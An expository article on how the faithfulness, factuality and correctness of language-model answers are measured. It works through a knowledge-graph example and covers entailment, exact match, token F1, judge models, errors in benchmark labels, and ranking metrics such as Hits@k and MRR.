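# Evaluation metrics for faithfulness of generated answers from language models

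## What it means for an answer to be faithful

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. Researchers call the unsupported or false parts *hallucination*. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, traced the word to computer vision, where it had the favourable sense of filling in plausible detail that an image lacks. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, traced its later use in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence, and then in summarization, where it meant content that the article did not support. Many authors now use it for any fluent statement that is false.

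Many systems try to reduce hallucination with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search component finds passages or facts relevant to the question, the system adds them to the prompt, and the model uses that prompt to write its answer. The added material is called the *source*. It can be ordinary text or come from a *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants). The answer to a knowledge-graph question is usually one or more items in the graph, and finding it often requires following several linked triples.

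### Faithfulness, factuality and correctness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports the content of an answer. *Factuality* is whether that content is true, regardless of what the source contains. *Correctness* is agreement with the *reference answer*, the answer or answers that a benchmark (a standard test set) lists as right.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and truth with a source that wrongly gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. The model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful because it contradicts the source. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful to the source, even though it is wrong.

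Correctness, meaning agreement with the reference answer, differs from both faithfulness and factuality because reference answers can be wrong or incomplete. For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, checked a subset, and found that 2.8% of the stored answers were wrong. A model that reproduced one of those errors would be correct without being factual. A factual answer can also be marked incorrect. "Who won NFL football coach of the year?" has a different true answer for each season, and a benchmark may store only one. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) lists this kind of ambiguity and incomplete reference answers among the reasons why some answers scored badly against the stored ones even though human graders accepted them.

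Faithfulness and factuality can differ greatly. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and an introductory sentence by the journalist. Trained annotators marked every part of these sentences that the rest of the article did not support. They found unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, which were presumably true but drew on knowledge that the rest of the article did not repeat. The systems' rates were similar, between 73.1% and 79.3%, but over 90% of the material they had added from outside the article was false. A faithfulness score alone would therefore have rated the journalists and the systems about equally. These models were small by present standards, so their rates should not be applied to current ones.

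A separate literature, which includes *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), uses "faithfulness" to mean that a model's stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer.

### The Lou Seal question

Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, tested language models on questions over knowledge graphs, and the worked demonstration in their prompt makes a convenient test case for the measures that follow. Lightly reworded, the question is: in which years did the team whose mascot is Lou Seal win the World Series? The reference answers are 2010, 2012 and 2014. The original prompt had triples for all three titles. Suppose instead that the search component misses the one for 2014, so that the source consists of these:

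- (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants)
- (San Francisco Giants, championships, 2010 World Series)
- (San Francisco Giants, championships, 2012 World Series)

Here are five answers that a model might give. An answer is "complete" if it includes every reference answer. Each verdict applies to the whole answer, so one bad year is enough for a "no". Claim-by-claim scoring, which gives partial credit, comes later.

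| | Answer | Faithful | Factual | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | No: 2014 has no support | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | No: 2011 has no support | No | No |
| 4 | "I don't know." | Makes no claim | Makes no claim | No |
| 5 | "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | No: contradicts the 2010 triple | No | No |

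Answer 1 is the best that a system can do with this source alone. Answer 2 is more useful to the person asking, but it is unfaithful because 2014 is not from the three triples. Researchers disagree about whether to penalize such an answer. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept unsupported content in a summary if it was factual and improved the summary. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* takes a stricter view, arguing that a model should pass on only what its documents state or imply, so that users have grounds to trust the answer and an operator can update the system's knowledge by updating the documents. The strict view seems stronger where nobody checks the additions, given how many were false in the BBC study.

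Answers 3 and 5 both mention 2010 and 2011, but they make opposite claims about 2010. Any measure that only checks whether a correct year appears in the text will have trouble telling them apart.

Answer 4 is an *abstention*, and none of the three labels applies to it. It makes no claim about baseball, so nothing in it is unsupported or false. It was also needlessly cautious, because the source gave two of the three years. Each measure needs a convention for scoring abstentions, and the choice of convention can change a reported hallucination rate considerably.

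The reference answers are also flawed. They omit the five World Series that the Giants won in New York, where they played until 1957 (1905, 1921, 1922, 1933 and 1954). Someone who reads "the team" as the whole franchise would expect all eight winning years. Answer 2 includes every year on the benchmark's list, which is all that correctness requires, but a model that gave all eight would lose marks for the extra five.

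### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers usually classify hallucinations by their relation to the source. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. In Answer 5, the denial of the 2010 title is intrinsic. The years 2014 in Answer 2 and 2011 in Answer 3 are both extrinsic, although 2014 is true and 2011 is false. The absence of 2011 from the titles listed in the triples would contradict Answer 3 only if the list were complete, and it isn't, because 2014 is also missing.

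Maynez and colleagues had earlier defined the two categories differently from Ji, by where the material came from. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misuses material in the article and extrinsic if it adds something new. They labelled "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty. But they objected only that the article does not confirm the claim, which would make it extrinsic under Ji's wording.

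*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) describes extrinsic hallucinations as output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. Any baseball encyclopedia confirms the 2014 title, so 2014 is no longer extrinsic under this definition. The survey then replaces the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction with *factuality hallucination*, a mismatch with real-world facts, and *faithfulness hallucination*, a mismatch with the user's input or within the answer itself. Faithfulness hallucination is broad enough to include errors unrelated to any retrieved source, such as answering "Paris" when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish, or going from 2*x* = 8 to *x* = 3.

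The sharpest change came with the taxonomy in HalluLens. Bang and colleagues kept the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but tied each to a different body of evidence:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input: it contradicts the supplied context or lacks support there.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

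This scheme does not cover factuality. It also classifies the year 2014 differently from Ji's scheme. The year is intrinsic here because the input does not support it. It cannot be extrinsic because it agrees with Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume is in the training data of most advanced models. A paper that reports "extrinsic hallucinations" would therefore count Answer 2 against the model if it used Ji's definition, but not if it used the HalluLens definition.

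Bang and colleagues separated hallucination from factuality because the two are judged against different sources and have different remedies. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, whose claims can be disputed or go out of date, while judging hallucination, as they define it, requires only what the model had access to. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge, whereas retrieval adds knowledge. Under their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating, so they reclassified TruthfulQA, a well-known test built around common human misconceptions, as mainly a test of factuality.

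Answers are hard to check against a model's training data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. It draws its questions from Wikipedia pages and checks the answers against the same pages. A factuality test based on Wikipedia would grade those answers in much the same way. The distinction between faithfulness to training data and factuality therefore rests mostly on the choice of questions, which Bang and colleagues limit to material the model should have seen in training.

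Liu and colleagues tried to unify these senses in one definition. They argued that every evaluation assumes a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), a view of it that the model is given, and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Given those, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. They illustrated the need for such a definition with an example in which the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

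The scheme is useful for exposing assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether missing support counts as an error. If the three triples are the whole reference world, the 2014 title is "unknown". An unknown claim is not a hallucination under this definition, though Ji and Maynez would both count it as one.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". It is safest to use "hallucination" for both unsupported and false content, and to check which of the two each score counts.

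### Scoring against a source and against a reference answer

A faithfulness score compares the answer with the source and needs no reference answer, while a correctness score compares the answer with a reference answer and can be computed without the source. The two scores rank Answers 1 and 2 in opposite orders.

*Textual entailment* is the usual way to make "supports" precise. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. An entailment classifier assigns a pair of texts one of three labels: entailment, neutral or contradiction. When the first text is the source and the second is the answer, entailment corresponds to support, neutral to extrinsic hallucination and contradiction to intrinsic hallucination, in Ji's sense. Maynez and colleagues trained such a classifier and compared its scores with their annotators' judgments. The scores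 had a moderate rank correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Their correlation with factuality was only 0.264, which is unsurprising because the classifier checks the summary only against the source.

A system can get a perfect entailment score by copying the first sentence of its source document, since, as Maynez and colleagues pointed out, a document always entails its own first sentence. For example, "Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants" would pass but contain no information about the World Series. Maynez and colleagues recommended pairing entailment with a measure that uses a reference.

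A *judge model*, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer, can apply either standard, but it also draws on its own knowledge. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, inserted true information that was missing from the source articles into news summaries, such as that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom". They found that the judges' own knowledge biased their verdicts, and that these true additions were the main obstacle to good performance. A judge with 2014 in its training data could accept Answer 2 for the same reason.

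*Precision* and *recall* are the basic arithmetic for comparing an answer with a list. Let *A* be the set of items in the answer and *R* the set of items in the reference:

- Precision, *P* = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|, is the share of the answer's items that are in the reference.
- Recall, *Q* = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, is the share of the reference items that the answer includes.
- *F1* = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*) is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. With precision 1 and recall 0.1, F1 is 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55.

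The items can be years, claims or single words. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* gives an example with words, in which the question is where the band One Direction are from and the reference answer is "London, England". The model's response begins "One Direction are from London, England". Two of these six words are in the reference, so precision is one third. Both reference words appear, so recall is 1, and F1 is only 0.5 even though the answer is correct. The model then adds that the band is from Mullingar, in Ireland, which is true, but the supplied passage does not support it. F1 for the full response drops to 0.36.

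F1 drops there because the response got longer, and it would have dropped just as far if the passage had mentioned Mullingar. To detect the missing support, a metric has to compare the response with the passage instead. K-Precision does this crudely, by measuring the share of the response's words that occur in the supplied passage.

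## Matching an answer against a reference answer

A benchmark can compare an answer with its reference by whole strings, single words or meaning, and the choice can change a system's score by ten points or more.

### Five matching rules

Scoring programs first *normalize* the answer and the reference, usually by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. Let *a* be the normalized answer, *r* the normalized reference, and |*a*| and |*r*| their lengths in words.

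- *Exact match* is 1 if *a* and *r* are identical and 0 otherwise.
- *Token-level F1* is the F1 score with words as the items. If the two texts have *c* words in common, counting repeats, it equals 2*c* / (|*a*| + |*r*|).
- *ROUGE-L*, which some studies also use to label answers when they test hallucination detectors, takes account of word order. It replaces *c* with *L*, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Its balanced form is 2*L* / (|*a*| + |*r*|).
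- *Substring matching* is 1 if *r* occurs anywhere inside *a* and 0 otherwise.
- *Judge-model grading* is 1 if a judge model, given the question, the reference and the answer, decides that the answer agrees with the reference, and 0 otherwise.

If a benchmark stores several wordings of an answer, the scorer compares the model's answer with each and keeps the highest score. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 models on about 18,000 factual questions, used rules to generate such variants, for example "W Shakespeare" for "William Shakespeare".

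The three years in the Lou Seal question are parts of one answer, not alternative wordings, so a scorer's designer has to choose how to treat them. For the first three measures, the table below uses the single string "2010, 2012 and 2014" as the reference. For the other two, it follows *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024), which passed an answer if it contained any one of the stored answers. The paper's judge prompt had the same rule and included a worked example about the baseball player Mattingly's teams. The stored answer is the Yankees, and the prompt told the judge to accept a reply that also names the Los Angeles Dodgers. The last column gives the verdicts that this prompt calls for, which a real judge might not always reach.

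| | Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Substring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | 0 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |

Answer 1 fails exact match although all of it is true and the source supports it. Answer 5 passes the substring test because it contains "2010", even though it denies that the team won the title that year. Knowledge-graph papers, such as *BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025), often report this any-answer test as *Hit*. A stricter version that required all three years would reject Answer 5, but it would also reject Answer 1 and still pass "The team did not win in 2010, 2012 or 2014". A reply that listed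 every year since 1900 would pass both versions.

Token F1 gives partial credit, but some of it is for words that don't carry the answer. Half of the overlap between Answer 3 and the reference is the word "and". ROUGE-L also penalizes differences in order, which makes little sense for a list. For example, "2014, 2012 and 2010" has a token F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of 0.5.

The judge column shows a different weakness: a judge has to use its own knowledge to assess details that aren't on the stored list. Neither the extra team in the worked example nor the extra year in Answer 3 is on the list. The team is harmless because Mattingly managed the Dodgers, but the year is false.

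No column puts Answer 1 above Answer 2, which is the order that faithfulness requires.

### How far the rules disagree

In an experiment by Kujanpää and colleagues, the judge accepted many more answers than substring matching did. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions about a set of documents without seeing them, by teaching it to reproduce the word probabilities of a copy of itself that had the relevant document in its prompt. The test had 4,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. When the trained model also had retrieved passages to read, the judge accepted 90.0% of its answers and substring matching accepted 78.1%. Without the passages, the figures were 88.4% and 69.1%.

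Some of this gap comes from differences in wording that don't matter, such as "six" for "6". But the gap is wider without retrieval, so retrieval improves the score by 1.6 points according to the judge and 9.0 according to substring matching. The stored answers in this test are phrases from the documents, which a model can copy when it has the passages in its prompt. A model that answers from memory is more likely to word the same fact differently.

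Kujanpää and colleagues concluded that the ranking of methods was the same under judge grading and substring matching, apart from a larger gap between systems with and without retrieval. That exception reverses one of their main comparisons. When the judge graded the answers, a version of the model trained on more of the documents' facts and run without retrieval averaged 90.5%, against 89.2% for the untrained model with retrieval. Under substring matching, the trained model averaged 72.3% and the untrained model with retrieval averaged 73.4%.

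Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, obtained a similar pattern with exact match. They scored models on a knowledge-graph test of their own and then had a judge model re-examine only the answers that had failed. GPT-4o, working without any facts, rose from 45.3% to 54.2%. When it had the triples needed for each question, it rose only from 82.5% to 84.9%. Exact match therefore puts the value of the triples at 37 points, and the judge-assisted score puts it at 31. (A judge that sees only failures can never lower a score, so any leniency on its part would inflate the second set of figures.)

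String matching thus favours systems that copy wording from their source, but an answer can copy wording and still make a claim the source doesn't support, as answer 5 does with "2010".

### How well judge models agree with people

The judge's higher scores are an improvement only if people would have given the same grades. The simplest check is the share of answers on which judge and human agree, but this can be high by accident. If people accept 90% of the answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

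κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) recommends kappa over correlation alone, since correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that marked every answer one grade higher than the human graders did would correlate perfectly with them but never agree with them.

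Model judges agree with humans most on short factual answers. Sun and colleagues asked their models to be as brief as possible and found that ChatGPT's grades matched human judgment on 98% of 840 answers. Kujanpää's group checked 1,000 grades by hand and found 2.2% clearly wrong, nearly all of them right answers that the judge had rejected. They did not check grades for the untrained model working without retrieval, where a second judge model differed most from the first. On the Wikipedia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted 61.2% of its own answers, while the second judge accepted 51.1%. The low error rate may therefore not hold when a model grades answers it gave without retrieval.

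More recent studies report lower agreement than Sun did, and also compare it with the agreement between human raters. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge given both a correct and an incorrect answer for comparison agreed with two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of answers (κ = 0.81 and 0.73). The raters agreed with each other on 95.7% (κ = 0.92). *BLUEX v2* (2026) used open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, graded one criterion at a time. The judge's kappa with two reviewers was 0.69 and 0.64, and the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.82. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between judge and humans on questions about statutes. Its table of verdicts implies a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two human raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives a median of 0.78 over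 ten studies, though it covers many tasks besides short answers.

Judges can err in either direction. In *BLUEX v2* the judge was usually too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* it was too strict: in 10.8% of all cases it rejected an answer that people had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they had rejected. A system that scored 72.0% under human grading would have scored 62.1% with this judge. No standard correction will fix both cases, so each benchmark needs its own sample of human grades.

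Judges are least reliable on answers that are partly right, such as Answer 1, which is accurate but incomplete. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. The best judge's agreement with the human labels was 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" were counted alike, and 68.7% when only "correct" was counted. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and a scale from 0 to 2. For correctness, the judge gave an average of 1.44 and people gave 1.24, with a kappa of only 0.14. For support in the retrieved text, the averages were almost equal (1.67 and 1.63), but kappa was still only 0.40, so similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

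### Errors in the reference answers

All of these rules depend on the stored answer being right. Zhang and colleagues checked random samples from 16 public sets of knowledge-graph questions, more than 1,000 items in all. Two annotators checked each item and settled disagreements by discussion. They report that 57% of the items were correct on average, although the rates they list for the individual sets average about 56%. The rates were lower for the two most popular sets, at 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), which builds on WebQSP. About 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 used one or both.

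The samples were small. For WebQSP it was 100 questions, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way, and most other sets had 60. The audit also failed some items because the question was vague or unanswerable, so 48% is not the share of WebQSP's labels that are false. Still, many of the labels are plainly bad:

- *Wrong.* For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", WebQSP stores 2005. For the year in which Michael Jordan returned to the NBA it stores 1984, when he first joined.
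- *Outdated.* The president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- *Incomplete.* GraphQuestions, another of the sets, lists the lion as a supporter of the British coat of arms and omits the unicorn.

Some questions have too many reference answers. For example, "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?" has 153, of which 94 are distinct. Exact match causes further errors. The reference answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" is marked wrong.

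If such errors affected every system equally, they would only make differences look smaller. If no system can score on a share *e* of the questions, a true gap of *g* between two systems appears as (1 − *e*)*g*. With *e* at 0.48, a ten-point lead would look like about five points.

Published scores can exceed the share of sound questions in a benchmark. Mavromatis and colleagues reported a Hit of 87.1% on WebQSP. If 52% of the questions are sound, a system that answered all of those correctly would still need another 35 points from questions that failed the audit. Some of those points may be deserved, because a badly worded question can still have a good label. Others come from labels that are easy to match, such as Darwin's 153 books, or from labels that repeat what the knowledge graph contains.

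Humala is an example of the last kind. WebQSP's labels come from Freebase, a knowledge graph unmaintained since 2016. A system that repeats "Humala" from Freebase is faithful to its source and correct by the benchmark, but its answer is false. A model that names the current president from memory gives a true answer, but it is unfaithful to the source and the benchmark marks it wrong. Outdated labels therefore favour systems that rely on the old graph over systems that draw on newer knowledge. A small lead may come entirely from the flawed questions. Mavromatis and colleagues led the next best system in their WebQSP comparison by 3.0 points.

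Zhang and colleagues' remedy is KGQAGen, which generates questions whose answers a program can check. It starts from an entity in Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers keep up to date, and gathers neighbouring triples until a language model judges that they can support a question of at least two steps. The model then writes the question, the answers, the triples that justify them and a formal database query. A program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results don't match the model's answers, a second model gets up to three attempts to repair the query, and the program drops the question if they all fail. This left 10,787 of 15,451 questions, and a manual check of 300 found 289 correct (96.3%). Anyone can rerun the queries later to find answers that have gone out of date, but the procedure can't catch errors in Wikidata itself.

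Even a dataset with correct labels may not test whether a system uses its source. The audit rated 98.7% of the answers in FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, as correct. But GPT-4o scored 90.4% on it by exact match without access to the graph, so a high score is weak evidence that a system used the graph.

### When following instructions looks like failure

A system can also lose marks for being faithful. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, scored six models from three companies by token F1 on 125 questions over Wikidata. One prompt told the models to answer "using only the provided facts", the kind of instruction developers add to keep a model faithful. When Canedo kept this instruction but removed the facts, the models scored 0.035. They scored 0.299 when asked, also without facts, to answer to the best of their knowledge.

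The models with the strict instruction were no less capable, but they had no facts to use and mostly followed the instruction by declining to answer. Declining was the faithful response, yet F1 gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

This effect had already misled Canedo once. In an earlier comparison, Canedo gave the strict instruction to the models that had graph facts but not to the models that had none. The facts appeared to lower F1 on harder questions, by 0.082 on those that involved three relations in the graph and by 0.338 on those that involved four. When both groups of models received the strict instruction, the facts raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147 respectively, though the last figure rests on 12 questions and is not statistically significant. Canedo retracted the original finding.

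Canedo then tried to measure how much the strict instruction lowers scores when the models do have the right facts, but the result depended on the scoring program. The program first looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which the strict prompt demanded. The more permissive prompt, which let models add their own knowledge, set no format, and models often replied in ordinary prose. For these replies, the program used a fallback rule that searched the free text. The strict instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with the fallback on, but to raise it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same stored replies.

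The fallback had rescued 76 replies, all from the permissive prompt. It changed the average score over the whole study by 0.003, so checking that average would not have revealed the problem. Canedo concluded that the experiment could not measure how much the instruction hurt performance. A fair test would need the same output format under both prompts and a scorer already checked on replies of each kind.

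### What a match can show about faithfulness

Canedo scored models' cited evidence separately from their answers by counting how many of the cited triples were in the prompt. Of seven notations for the triples, the one with the highest answer F1 (0.589) had the lowest share of genuine citations (79.6%). With a plain table, F1 was almost the same, but 90.7% of citations were genuine.

A match with the reference answer can help judge faithfulness once we also know what the source contained. If the source lacks the answer, a match means the model added it. Canedo created this situation by giving models the facts for a different question. Under the permissive prompt, they still scored 0.231. Their F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all of the score came from answers from memory.

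If the source does contain the answer, a match is weaker evidence, because the model may have read the answer or remembered it. A wrong answer is stronger evidence, provided the label is correct, because it suggests that the model misread or ignored the source. A text search is not enough to establish that the source contains the answer. Canedo's program looked for the reference answer anywhere among the supplied triples, and 11 of the three-relation questions passed. In 3 of the 11, the triples included the answer's name but did not connect it to the question.

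## Ranking measures: Hits@k and mean reciprocal rank

Some systems return a list of candidate answers, ranked from best to worst. Ranking measures score the list by how close a correct answer is to the top. Papers on language models also report these measures, although a model that writes a single answer may not have ranked any candidates.

### The two formulas

Suppose that a test has *n* questions, and let *r*ᵢ be the rank of the first right answer to question *i*.

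- *Hits@k* = (number of questions with *r*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*
- *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) = (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ) / *n*

A question with no right answer on its list adds 0 to both sums.

If the first correct answers to three questions are at ranks 1, 2 and 10, Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3, Hits@10 is 1, and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. If the third answer drops from rank 10 to rank 11, Hits@10 falls to 2/3, while MRR falls by only 0.003. A further drop to rank 1,000 doesn't change Hits@10. MRR depends mostly on the top few ranks. Moving the second answer from rank 2 to rank 1, with the third still at rank 10, would raise MRR from 0.53 to 0.70.

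Researchers disagree about whether MRR depends too much on the top ranks. A fall from first place to second lowers a question's score by 0.5, as much as a fall from second place off the list. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, wrote that MRR has serious flaws and that nobody should rely on it. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, noted that others contest those arguments.

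### Tasks that produce a real ranking

MRR entered question answering through TREC, a series of workshops that evaluate text search. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the process. From 1999, each system returned up to five ranked answers per question, and human assessors looked for the first right one. In 2002 the organizers switched to exactly one answer per question and required systems to rank the questions from most to least confident in the answer. One system outscored another that had 19 more right answers, because it was better at ranking its right answers first.

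Hits@k became standard in *link prediction*, the task of finding triples missing from a knowledge graph. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) represented each entity and relation as a list of numbers, trained so that adding the relation's list to the subject's gives a result close to the object's. To test the model, the researchers removed the subject or object from a known triple, tried every entity in the graph in its place and ranked the entities by the model's distance between that sum and the object. On FB15k, a sample of Freebase, each test ranked up to 14,951 candidates.

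Ranking every candidate creates a problem when a question has several right answers. Suppose the test triple is (San Francisco Giants, championships, 2014 World Series) and the model ranks 2010 first, 2012 second and 2014 third. The *raw* rank of 2014 is 3, although both candidates above it are right. Bordes and colleagues introduced a *filtered* protocol, which removes all other triples in the dataset from the ranking, so 2014 moves up to first place. Their model's Hits@10 on FB15k was 34.9% raw and 47.1% filtered. The filter can remove only right answers that are in the dataset, so if the 1954 title is missing, a model is still penalized for ranking it above 2014.

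Scores also depend on the number of candidates. Random guessing among *N* candidates gives an expected Hits@k of *k*/*N*, so the expected Hits@10 is 71% with 14 candidates and 0.07% with 14,951. Hoyt and colleagues proposed an adjustment, (*M* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *M* is the score and *E* is its expected value under random ranking. The result is 0 for chance performance and 1 for a perfect score. One of the models they tested had a higher MRR on a graph of 14 entities than on a graph of about 40,000, but its adjusted MRR was higher on the larger graph.

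### How ties inflated published scores

When a model gives several candidates the same score, the evaluation program needs a rule for ordering them. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that some neural models produced a huge number of ties. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had exactly the same score as the right answer. The evaluation code for these models placed the right answer ahead of any wrong candidates tied with it. Under that rule, a model that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect result.

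Sun, Vashishth and colleagues re-ran the tests on FB15k-237, a harder version of FB15k, and broke the ties at random. The MRR of the model CapsE fell from a reported 0.523 to 0.150, and that of another model, ConvKB, fell from 0.396 to 0.243. An older model, ConvE, had almost no ties and scored 0.324 whether the right answer was placed first or last among them. CapsE's reported score was therefore much higher than ConvE's, but its score with random tie-breaking was less than half of ConvE's.

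Berrendorf and colleagues recommended averaging the best and worst ranks that the tie allows, which gives the same result every time. If all *N* candidates tie, the right answer gets rank (*N* + 1)/2, about what it would get from random scores. Random tie-breaking is also still used, for example in *GLIDR* (2025).

*MLMLM* (2020) used a language model to produce such a ranking, ordering entities by the average likelihood of their names. Most question-answering systems, however, use only the text the model writes, so any ranking has to come from another source.

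### The order of a written list

The simplest approach is to treat the first item in the answer as rank 1. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, define Hits@1 in this way, as the share of questions for which the first item on the answer list is a reference answer. (Many other papers replace Hits@1 with Hit, which ignores order.)

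In their system, a language model plans the search, a program turns the plan into a database query, and the database returns the answers. Their example query, for Richard Nixon's spouse, contains no sorting instruction, so the database may return several results in any order, and a result's position doesn't indicate confidence. Which result comes first also affects the score. On the CWQ questions, their system had an average F1 of 0.830 but a Hits@1 of only 0.803. A question whose first result is right adds 1 to the Hits@1 total and at most 1 to the F1 total, so F1 can be higher only if some lists have a right answer behind a wrong one. If both scores cover the same questions, that must have happened on at least 2.7% of them.

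When a language model writes the list itself, the order may follow the source, the calendar or habit. Answers 1 and 2 to the Lou Seal question start with 2010, which is both the earliest title and the first one in the triples. Scored by position, the first three answers come out as follows:

| | Answer | Hits@1 | Hits@2 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
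| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Answer 3 would get full marks if it read "2010 and 2011", which makes the same two claims. Answers 1 and 2 tie, although the first is incomplete and the second goes beyond its source.

### Repeated samples and beams

A program can also put the same question to a model many times and rank the answers by frequency. This order reflects a kind of confidence, since the frequencies estimate how likely the model is to give each answer. But a model can be consistently wrong, and small samples produce ties. If five answers appear once each in twenty attempts, their order is arbitrary.

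A sampled list may also omit the right answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though a score based on the model's internal states ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. A sampled list is therefore stronger evidence of what a model tends to say than of what it has stored.

*Beam search* builds several answers in parallel and keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. Its outputs can be ranked by probability, but the top candidates are often minor variants of one answer. *Diverse beam search* divides the beams into groups and penalizes a group for resembling earlier ones. This produces more varied answers, but their order partly reflects the penalty.

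### Token probabilities

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, these probabilities rank the possible answers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that the probabilities may approximate how often each answer would appear if the question were repeated, but that the method fails for longer answers. For example, the token "San" could begin "San Francisco" or "San Diego".

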